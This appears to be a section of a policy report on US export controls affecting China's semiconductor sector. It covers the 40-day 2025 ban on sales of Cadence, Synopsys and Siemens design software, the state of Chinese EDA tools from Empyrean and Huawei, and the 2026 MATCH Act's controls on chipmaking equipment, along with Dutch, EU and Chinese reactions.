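BIS wrote to Cadence and Siemens on 23 May 2025. According to Kirkland & Ellis's (2025) summary of Cadence's public filing, the company now needed a licence to supply software or technology under the two codes if any party to the deal was in China, or was a Chinese military user anywhere. BIS cited an unacceptable risk of military use. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May, just after publishing its quarterly results, and suspended its financial forecasts the same day (Synopsys, 2025).

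The trade dispute explains the timing better than the military risk does, since nothing suggests that the risk changed in the 40 days the ban lasted. Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) describes the ban as a response to Beijing's slow approval of rare earth exports, which Washington thought violated the spirit of the Geneva trade agreement. Talks in London in June did not end the ban at once. BIS withdrew the letters on 2 July with immediate effect, according to a Cadence filing that TipRanks quotes. Verdict describes an exchange in which the United States lifted its restrictions on design software, ethane and jet engines, and China agreed to approve rare earth exports.

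The letters restricted direct sales of American software, so BIS didn't need the FDPR. The episode is still relevant to the rule's force, because a foreign chip designer that defies the FDPR risks losing this software, and one that wants to remove every American link has to work without it.

### Waiting for the software to come back

By 29 May, customers in mainland China could no longer download Cadence's software but could keep using their existing licences, according to an AI-generated summary from Caixin (2025). Synopsys's software was still available at that point. Synopsys then told its staff in China to halt sales and services, Verdict reported, citing Reuters. Trivium China's *Synopsys halts China sales amid uncertainty over EDA export controls* (2025) noted that the exact scope of the restrictions was still unclear.

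Shares in Chinese suppliers jumped as investors expected them to gain, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Chip Design Software Stocks Jump as Synopsys, Cadence Weigh Impact*. But sales figures for the largest supplier, Empyrean of Beijing, show no rush of new customers. Its revenue rose 8.4 percent in 2025 to 1.325 billion yuan, according to accounts audited by 大信会计师事务所. Quartr's *Empyrean Technology (301269) H2 2025 earnings summary* gives growth of 21 percent in 2024, before the cut-off, and just under 10 percent in the first quarter of 2026.

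One company's revenue is a limited guide, since customers take months to choose design software and some may have tested Chinese tools without paying much for them. But most customers had little reason to switch within 40 days. If they all held three-year licences that expired evenly over time, about 4 percent of the licences would have run out during the ban. A third would have run out if the ban had lasted a year, and all of them if it had lasted three years.

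The old suppliers quickly resumed business. *Chinese Chipmakers See Relief as US Lifts EDA Tool Curbs* (Ning, 2025) quotes a manager at a Shanghai chip company who had received notice from a foreign supplier that sales could resume. *US lifts chip design export curbs on China* (Ma and Zhong, 2025) reports that Siemens restored sales and technical support.

### Copies, updates and foundry files

A fab must replace a worn-out laser chamber or stop the machine, but installed software doesn't wear out. A software supplier can refuse only what the customer needs next, starting with the key that unlocks the program when the licence is due for renewal. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security clarified how its controls apply to these keys.

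The supplier can also withhold updates and the engineers who help when a design fails its checks. Updates matter most when a customer moves to a new manufacturing process. A foundry provides a design kit for each process, a set of files that describe how the transistors behave and which shapes the fab can print. Foundries and software companies prepare these kits together, and an old version of the software may not work properly with a new kit. A Chinese company that keeps designing for the same SMIC process could therefore use its old copies for years, but one moving to TSMC's newest process would soon need updates it could not get.

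An embargo on software does little harm at first, whereas an embargo on machine parts tends to hurt most at first. The harm from a software embargo grows each year until Chinese tools improve faster than the old copies go out of date. The 40-day ban in 2025 ended long before that harm would have peaked.

Huawei has been cut off for much longer. The three suppliers have not been allowed to sell to it since 2020, and WinFuture's *Chips made in China* notes that it could no longer update the software it had. In March 2023 Huawei claimed to have developed, with Chinese partners, tools for designing chips at 14 nanometres and above. Five months later it released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor. That chip was evidently beyond the range of the tools Huawei had announced, and its engineers may have designed it with old copies of the American software.

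Software is also easy to pass on. Between 2015 and 2020, Cadence's Chinese subsidiary supplied design products 56 times to an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List. Cadence admitted that employees of the subsidiary had knowingly supplied organisations that develop supercomputers for China's military. BIS imposed a $95 million penalty on Cadence in July 2025, the same month it withdrew the letters.

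### Which steps Chinese software covers

Empyrean's chairman, Liu Weiping, estimates that designing a chip and preparing it for packaging and testing takes about 60 core tools. He told 杨 (2026), in *华大九天董事长刘伟平：后摩尔时代工具革命 EDA开辟芯片设计新路径*, that Empyrean had usable versions of 80 percent of them and would develop or buy the rest, which is about 12 tools. The tools he counts vary widely in quality. Tom's Hardware reports that no Chinese company offers a full set of digital design tools that can compete with Western ones for advanced processes.

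| Step | What Chinese companies offer | What is missing or unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Analog, radio and memory design | Full sets from Empyrean, with analog tools for processes down to 5 nanometres | Little; Empyrean claims world-class quality |
| Digital simulation and prototyping | Hardware from S2C, in which Empyrean bought a 7.78 percent stake | A complete set from one supplier |
| Digital synthesis and place-and-route | Empyrean tools for processes down to 7 nanometres | Competitive results on advanced chips |
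| Sign-off | Phlexing's tools for signal delay and power supply; layout checks from Empyrean | Evidence from customers outside Huawei's circle |
| Mask correction | A product that the start-up SEIDA promised for early 2024 | Any public sign of that product |

The figures for process generations come from MForum.ru's *Микроэлектроника* (2025), and the account of SEIDA comes from Xataka's *El último eslabón que le faltaba a Huawei para prescindir de Occidente*.

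Empyrean's strength in analog design doesn't help a company that makes AI processors, since those are mostly digital. Such a company needs software for synthesis and place-and-route, the steps where Chinese suppliers are furthest behind, and design kits that work with the Chinese tools. Liu said Empyrean has kits for more than 70 percent of the processes at Chinese foundries, but he did not specify whether those include SMIC's most advanced ones.

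### Market shares

Estimates of the three Western companies' combined share of the Chinese market range from more than 70 percent (Xinhua figures cited by Verdict) to between 80 and 90 percent (Caixin's summary). With an elasticity of 2, the earlier formula implies that losing 70 percent of supply would make design software 3.3 times as expensive, and losing 90 percent would make it ten times as expensive.

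Liu puts the Chinese suppliers' share at about 20 percent and hopes it will reach at least half within three to five years. *国产 EDA 并购潮涌，AI+先进制程驱动“芯片之母”崛起* (吴 and 胡, 2025) forecasts that the Chinese market will grow 20 percent in 2026, to 22.2 billion yuan. If the market kept growing at that rate, Chinese suppliers would have to increase their sales by about 44 percent a year to reach half of it in five years, or 63 percent to do it in three. Empyrean's sales have lately grown by less than 10 percent a year. Takeovers could make Empyrean grow faster, but buying another Chinese supplier would not raise the Chinese suppliers' combined share.

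A second, longer ban would force customers to switch to Chinese software. Since July 2025 they have been able to buy the better American software again, so Chinese suppliers lost buyers who had no alternative and would have helped them find faults.

### New tools in 2026

Huawei may have found an area where Chinese software suppliers are less far behind. In May 2026 it presented LogicFolding, which stacks the circuits of one chip in layers to shorten the wires between them. Huawei hopes this will make up for the advanced lithography machines that China can't buy. Synopsys and Cadence sell software for stacking separate chips, but LogicFolding needs place-and-route software that arranges all the layers of one chip together. Researchers at Peking University built a prototype that reduced total wire length by 30 percent in tests on open-source designs, but it is a long way from a commercial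 product.

That November, Huawei and Phlexing presented two sign-off tools for such chips. According to IT之家's *华为与行芯科技打造“韬 EDA”，实现行业首次国产 EDA 工具串链成功*, Huawei had also linked Phlexing's software with other Chinese tools on a real project, which Phlexing's chairman called an industry first. If that is right, Chinese designers had no proven chain of this kind during the 2025 ban. Xataka's *Huawei acelera su plan para diseñar chips sin depender de Occidente* adds that the chain includes Empyrean's tools and that Huawei has yet to prove its larger promise in commercial products.

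AI agents are unlikely to remove the need for established tools soon. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* explains that agents propose changes to a design, then run conventional software to check them. Liu expects the same division of labour. Empyrean released its own agents in 2026. 聯合新聞網's *讓晶片設計24小時不間斷 陸國產EDA巨頭華大九天殺進Agent賽道* reports that the company claims to cut weeks of analog work to less than a day, but that its agent raised a processor's top speed only from 1.81 to 1.83 gigahertz in a digital test.

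Better Chinese software would still not let Chinese companies buy advanced chips freely abroad. Exame's *TSMC e Samsung suspendem entregas à China* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that TSMC and Samsung paused some deliveries to Chinese designers in November 2026 while they applied for American licences. Under the new rule, as Holland & Knight explain, the licence requirement depends partly on whether the chip's designer is approved or authorised under BIS's rules. A Chinese company could replace all its American software and still need a licence because of the foundries' machines. Chinese design software is therefore most useful to companies that, like Huawei, have their chips made in China.

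## The MATCH Act of 2026

BIS exempted Japan and the Netherlands from most of the December 2024 rule, and it can keep those exemptions for as long as it chooses. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill in Congress, would take away much of that choice. It would give allied governments a deadline for matching American controls on chipmaking machines. If they missed it, the Commerce Department would have to impose its own controls on their companies' sales to China.

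The bill would also make the availability of substitutes a factor in American law, by applying countrywide controls mainly to machines for which China has no comparable product in volume. A foreign toolmaker that replaced its American parts would gain little, because the bill also takes into account the chips inside a machine.

### Versions and status

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the first version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 2 April 2026. The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) followed on 13 April, with two sponsors from each party. Later that month Baumgartner wrote a milder version for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives,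 2026). By June the committee had approved the bill.

| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House committee substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Chinese chip companies singled out | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
| Servicing machines in covered fabs | Licence, which officials must refuse | Licence, which officials must refuse | Licence |
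| When the US controls an ally's companies | Unless officials certify that all allies have matched | If officials certify that talks have failed and delay would harm national security | Unless officials certify that all allies have matched |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. In June Baumgartner proposed adding it to the House version (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). In July the senators managing the Senate version added it to theirs, along with two bills on AI chips, according to an article republished by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). In November *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times) reported that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, wanted the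 Senate's provisions in the final bill. That suggests the House version lacked them.

On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to give the approval the negotiators needed. Eastland of Bloomberg reported that the negotiators had changed the three bills very little and expected to release the defence bill within days. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, although it has passed one every year for half a century. The Trump administration had given technical comments on the MATCH Act without endorsing it.

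Under one reported change, companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines but wouldn't be banned from doing so. The House committee had already adopted that approach in April, so the final text seems to follow the House on this point. The length of the final deadline was still unknown in early December.

### Which machines and which buyers

Every version combines two kinds of control. Countrywide controls stop sales of certain machines and components to any buyer in China except existing foreign-owned fabs, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix. The other controls cover almost anything with an American link, but they stop sales only to particular Chinese facilities, including advanced fabs and the plants of every Chinese toolmaker.

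The toolmaker provision would enact what McGuire proposed at the 2025 House hearing. A Japanese supplier could not sell Naura a flow controller that contained a chip, even if Chinese companies made equally good ones. The provision might still not cover the plain ceramic chuck discussed earlier.

The two April bills also covered companies with a joint venture, joint development agreement or similar arrangement with a covered company. A Chinese fab that helps Naura or AMEC improve an etcher may well have such an agreement, so these bills would have penalised the cooperation through which Chinese toolmakers learn. The committee's substitute dropped this provision and no longer singles out Huawei and Hua Hong.

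Both April bills covered all immersion lithography machines and several machines for memory and advanced chips, including cryogenic etchers, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. The substitute replaces this list with references to existing control codes. One code covers lithography machines, and the substitute removes one of its technical conditions, apparently the limit on overlay error. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* concluded that only immersion machines remained under a countrywide ban. That understates the substitute's scope, because it also refers to two broad codes for other equipment and lets officials add any machine that passes the test of Chinese production.

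### The test of Chinese production

A machine or component qualifies for the countrywide controls if China doesn't make it in volume with capabilities comparable to those of the global market leader's product. The Senate bill defines both conditions:

- **Comparable** means that advanced chipmakers based outside China would be indifferent between the Chinese machine and the market leader's for high-volume production, or would prefer the Chinese one. The comparison includes cost, speed, reliability and precision.
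- **Sufficient volume** means enough to meet 75 percent of current demand from China and the other countries of concern.

The MATCH Act counts only what China makes, while the foreign availability test in Part 768 of the EAR counts a product as available if China can get it from any source outside the United States. A Japanese etcher that competes with an American one would support lifting the American control under Part 768, but under the MATCH Act it is a reason to control the Japanese etcher too.

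Under the cost formula used earlier, with an elasticity of substitution of 2, losing foreign suppliers would raise costs by a third if Chinese toolmakers supplied 75 percent of a type of machine, the bill's threshold. At today's 31 percent share in etching, costs would more than triple. The Senate bill would therefore keep its controls until losing foreign machines did Chinese fabs only modest harm.

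Chinese companies might pass the volume test fairly soon in some areas. If total demand stayed the same and their sales kept growing at 2025 rates, they would reach 75 percent of the market in about two years for deposition, three for etching and four for inspection. This projection is generous, because those growth rates are easier to reach from a small base. Their machines would also have to satisfy foreign chipmakers, which is much harder. Chinese immersion lithography machines are much further from meeting either condition.

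Officials would have difficulty judging foreign chipmakers' preferences. Samsung and SK Hynix have reportedly tested AMEC etchers, but as insurance against American restrictions. Intel might reject an equally good Chinese etcher for security reasons, and officials would have to decide whether the rejection showed anything about the etcher's quality.

The timing of the test also matters. Both April bills compare products as of the date the act becomes law, so a Chinese machine that caught up in 2029 would not free foreign companies to sell competing machines to China. The substitute has no such date and requires a new review every year, so officials could release American and allied machines as Chinese companies caught up with them. Those machines would then compete for Chinese orders. Foreign toolmakers would therefore lose sales mainly while China still needed their products.

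Under Baumgartner's June amendment, officials would compare Chinese products with those sold by American and allied companies instead of those sold by the global market leader. The change may be meant to prevent comparisons with a Chinese-owned company, which could be the market leader in some categories and already is in dry stripping.

### The component list

The substitute directs officials to assess whether particular components are chokepoints. Its examples are electrostatic chucks, deep-ultraviolet light sources, certain radio-frequency power generators, matching networks, optics and lasers.

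The list fits the earlier ranking of etcher parts well if the allies take part. It includes chucks, generators and matching networks, and leaves out pumps, valves and flow controllers, which are easier to replace. FPGAs are also absent, perhaps because they are ordinary electronic components rather than parts made for chipmaking machines. Controls on optics, chucks and lasers would need German or Japanese cooperation.

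The list does not by itself control these parts. Officials could decide that none of them qualifies, but they would have to explain that decision to Congress and certify that the government had no information suggesting otherwise. That would be hard to certify for chucks or generators. Companies could confidentially give officials information that would help them judge products such as Hengyunchang's generators, though some of it would come from companies that want their rivals' parts controlled.

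### After the deadline

If the president signed the defence bill at the end of December 2026, a 150-day deadline would expire at the end of May 2027. The substitute's 240-day deadline would expire in late August, or in late October with the 60-day extension. At the recent rate of about 90 a year, Chinese fabs could import about 74 more of ASML's NXT:1980i machines in those 300 days, adding more than a fifth to the immersion fleet they had imported by early 2026. The substitute allows an extension only if officials report what they have done to prevent stockpiling, but until the deadline only the Dutch government could stop most of these sales.

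After that, the House versions apply controls by default. The Senate bill requires them only if US officials first certify that they have exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially harm national security. An administration wanting to avoid a dispute with the Netherlands could withhold that certification and leave Dutch companies outside the new controls, although the bill requires officials to certify one outcome or the other.

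The substitute gives the Commerce Department several ways to impose the controls. The department could end the exemptions in the existing equipment rules, which would apply the FDPR to ASML and Tokyo Electron. It could restrict the use of American components that are already under US jurisdiction, for example by forbidding ASML to put Cymer's lasers in machines bound for China. It could also rely on an existing ban on dealing in goods when a company knows that someone has violated the rules or is about to. That ban might reach engineers who service machines.

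The department would also have to write to the chief executives of foreign companies that make the covered machines and components, explaining their obligations and the penalties. The letters would make it hard for the companies to claim they did not know the rule.

### The case for the bill

The MATCH Act aims to stop adversaries from buying chokepoint machines that they cannot build themselves, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026) adds that it would close loopholes in servicing and in controls aimed at individual companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) describes supporters' worry that Chinese companies buy machines for older fabs and later move them to advanced ones.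 A countrywide ban would prevent this because no Chinese fab would be allowed to buy the machines.

The main sales figures came from the House Select Committee on the CCP, which reported in October 2025 that Chinese customers bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest toolmakers in 2024. That was 66 percent more than in 2022, when the main controls began, and nearly 39 percent of the five companies' total sales.

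These figures show that China kept buying many foreign machines, but not how much of the growth came from weaker allied controls. Three of the five companies are American. Bernstein's figures for each company, shown earlier, fit the committee's argument better, except for KLA's. Much of the equipment Chinese fabs bought was for making older chips.

American toolmakers have mixed interests in the bill. It would stop ASML and Tokyo Electron from freely doing servicing work that American companies may not do. The substitute also requires officials to judge licence applications by the same standard, and provides that nothing in the act directs them to impose stricter controls on American companies alone. But the countrywide controls would also cover American machines, including any etchers that pass the test and that Lam Research can still sell to Chinese fabs making older chips. The article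 from Banks's office mentioned significant opposition in the technology industry to all three bills but did not describe the toolmakers' position separately.

### Dutch objections and ASML's warning

The Dutch government shares some of the security concerns but objects to the method. In June, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the government preferred to judge licence applications individually rather than refuse them for whole countries, according to Zhang in The Epoch Times. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that by November the government considered the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Rob Jetten calling the bill "extremely unwise". Maros Sefcovic, the EU's trade commissioner, also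 expressed serious concerns.

On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, cites a Reuters report that, if this failed, the Netherlands would ask Washington not to enforce the law and would work with the EU to limit its effects, possibly through countermeasures.

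Estimates of ASML's losses vary. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put up to $9 billion of sales at risk. ASML expects China to provide 20 percent of its revenue in 2026, so $9 billion would be all of its Chinese sales if its total sales were $45 billion. The actual loss should be smaller than its total Chinese sales, because existing foreign-owned fabs could still buy. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reported that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, expected a servicing ban to cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent. Servicing in China earned about 4 percent of revenue in 2025, so he was presumably also counting new machines that fabs would not buy if nobody could maintain them. The softer servicing provision would reduce that loss if Washington granted licences.

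Dassen also argued in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology. The learning effect described earlier partly supports this, but after seven years without ASML's EUV machines, China has only a prototype. If good Chinese immersion machines remain scarce until the 2030s, as the Center for Technology and Statecraft assumes, a ban that expired at the end of 2031 would cover most of the period when it could hurt China. The risk to ASML would be greater afterwards, when it might face a rival with five more years of practice.

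### Beijing's response

China's Ministry of Commerce said in April that it would assess the bill and take countermeasures it considered necessary. China protested again in July, when senators added the bill to the defence package (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Regulations that Beijing issued in early April matter more for ASML. According to Zhang, they let Chinese authorities freeze assets, restrict trade and impose fines when foreign companies help implement foreign laws that Beijing thinks improperly reach beyond their borders. A company that stopped servicing Chinese fabs on Washington's orders could fall under them. ASML warned in its 2025 annual report that such countermeasures could expose it to "conflicting regulations and legal liabilities".

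These regulations let Beijing make the same kind of threat against ASML that Washington can make under the FDPR, because ASML has sales, staff and property in China. But ASML sells much less in China than in the rest of the world, and Beijing cannot withhold any input that ASML would find as hard to replace as Cymer's EUV source. Cutting off ASML would also deprive Chinese fabs of machines they still need. Beijing's threat would be much more credible if the American rule had already stopped ASML's sales to China.

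### What the Netherlands and Japan could do

If the Dutch government matched the American controls, American officials could lift their own controls on Dutch machines. ASML would lose most of its sales to Chinese-owned fabs, but could tell Beijing that it was obeying Dutch law. The Netherlands would have to give up the case-by-case licensing it wants to keep. Under the substitute, Washington would have to restore its controls within 60 days of deciding that Dutch licensing had become too lenient.

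If the government refused to match and ASML obeyed Washington anyway, the company would lose roughly the same sales. The government would avoid endorsing the ban and could seek compensation or concessions through the EU. But ASML would be more exposed to China's April regulations because it would be following a foreign law. Sjoerdsma's stated plan is closest to this option.

The Netherlands could also order ASML to keep supplying China, just as Britain and France ordered their companies to keep supplying the Soviet pipeline in 1982. A 1996 EU law can forbid European companies from complying with specified foreign sanctions. The EU applied it to renewed American sanctions on Iran in 2018, but most large European companies left Iran anyway because they had more business in the United States.

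ASML would face a similar choice with more at stake. As with TSMC and Tokyo Electron, defying the rule would pay only if the chance of a complete cut-off were below China's share of the company's revenue, which for ASML is 20 percent. Washington would be reluctant to go that far, but it could choose a narrower penalty, as Reagan did in 1982, such as blocking Cymer's lasers for immersion machines while still allowing exports of EUV sources.

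The EU could retaliate against the United States instead of trying to stop its own companies from complying. A 2023 law lets it answer economic coercion with tariffs and limits on services or public contracts. The Netherlands could even delay licences for ASML to ship EUV machines, which no other company could supply, to American fabs. That would be a powerful threat, but ASML would lose orders from some of its best customers, and the dispute could spread to defence.

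Japan has proportionally more revenue at stake because Tokyo Electron earns a much larger share of its revenue from China than ASML does. But some of Tokyo Electron's machines compete with Chinese ones that are improving quickly, so annual reviews might lift the restrictions on some of its etchers and deposition tools within a few years. ASML's immersion machines would probably stay restricted for longer because no Chinese company is close to replacing them.

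Neither government would gain much by waiting for the other to refuse. If Japan matched the American controls and the Netherlands did not, Tokyo Electron would lose Chinese sales while ASML kept selling, at least until the American rule took effect. If the Netherlands matched and Japan did not, Nikon could take some of ASML's immersion orders, although it makes only a small share of these machines. A threat to apply the FDPR to whichever country held out would reduce both governments' fear of losing business to the other.

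That leaves room for a more limited deal. The allies could stop selling new immersion machines to Chinese-owned fabs while Washington approved servicing for machines already in older fabs. ASML would keep part of its servicing income, and the Dutch government could say it had protected existing contracts. The United States would give up the chance to let the machines in those fabs deteriorate, including any that their owners might later divert to making advanced chips.
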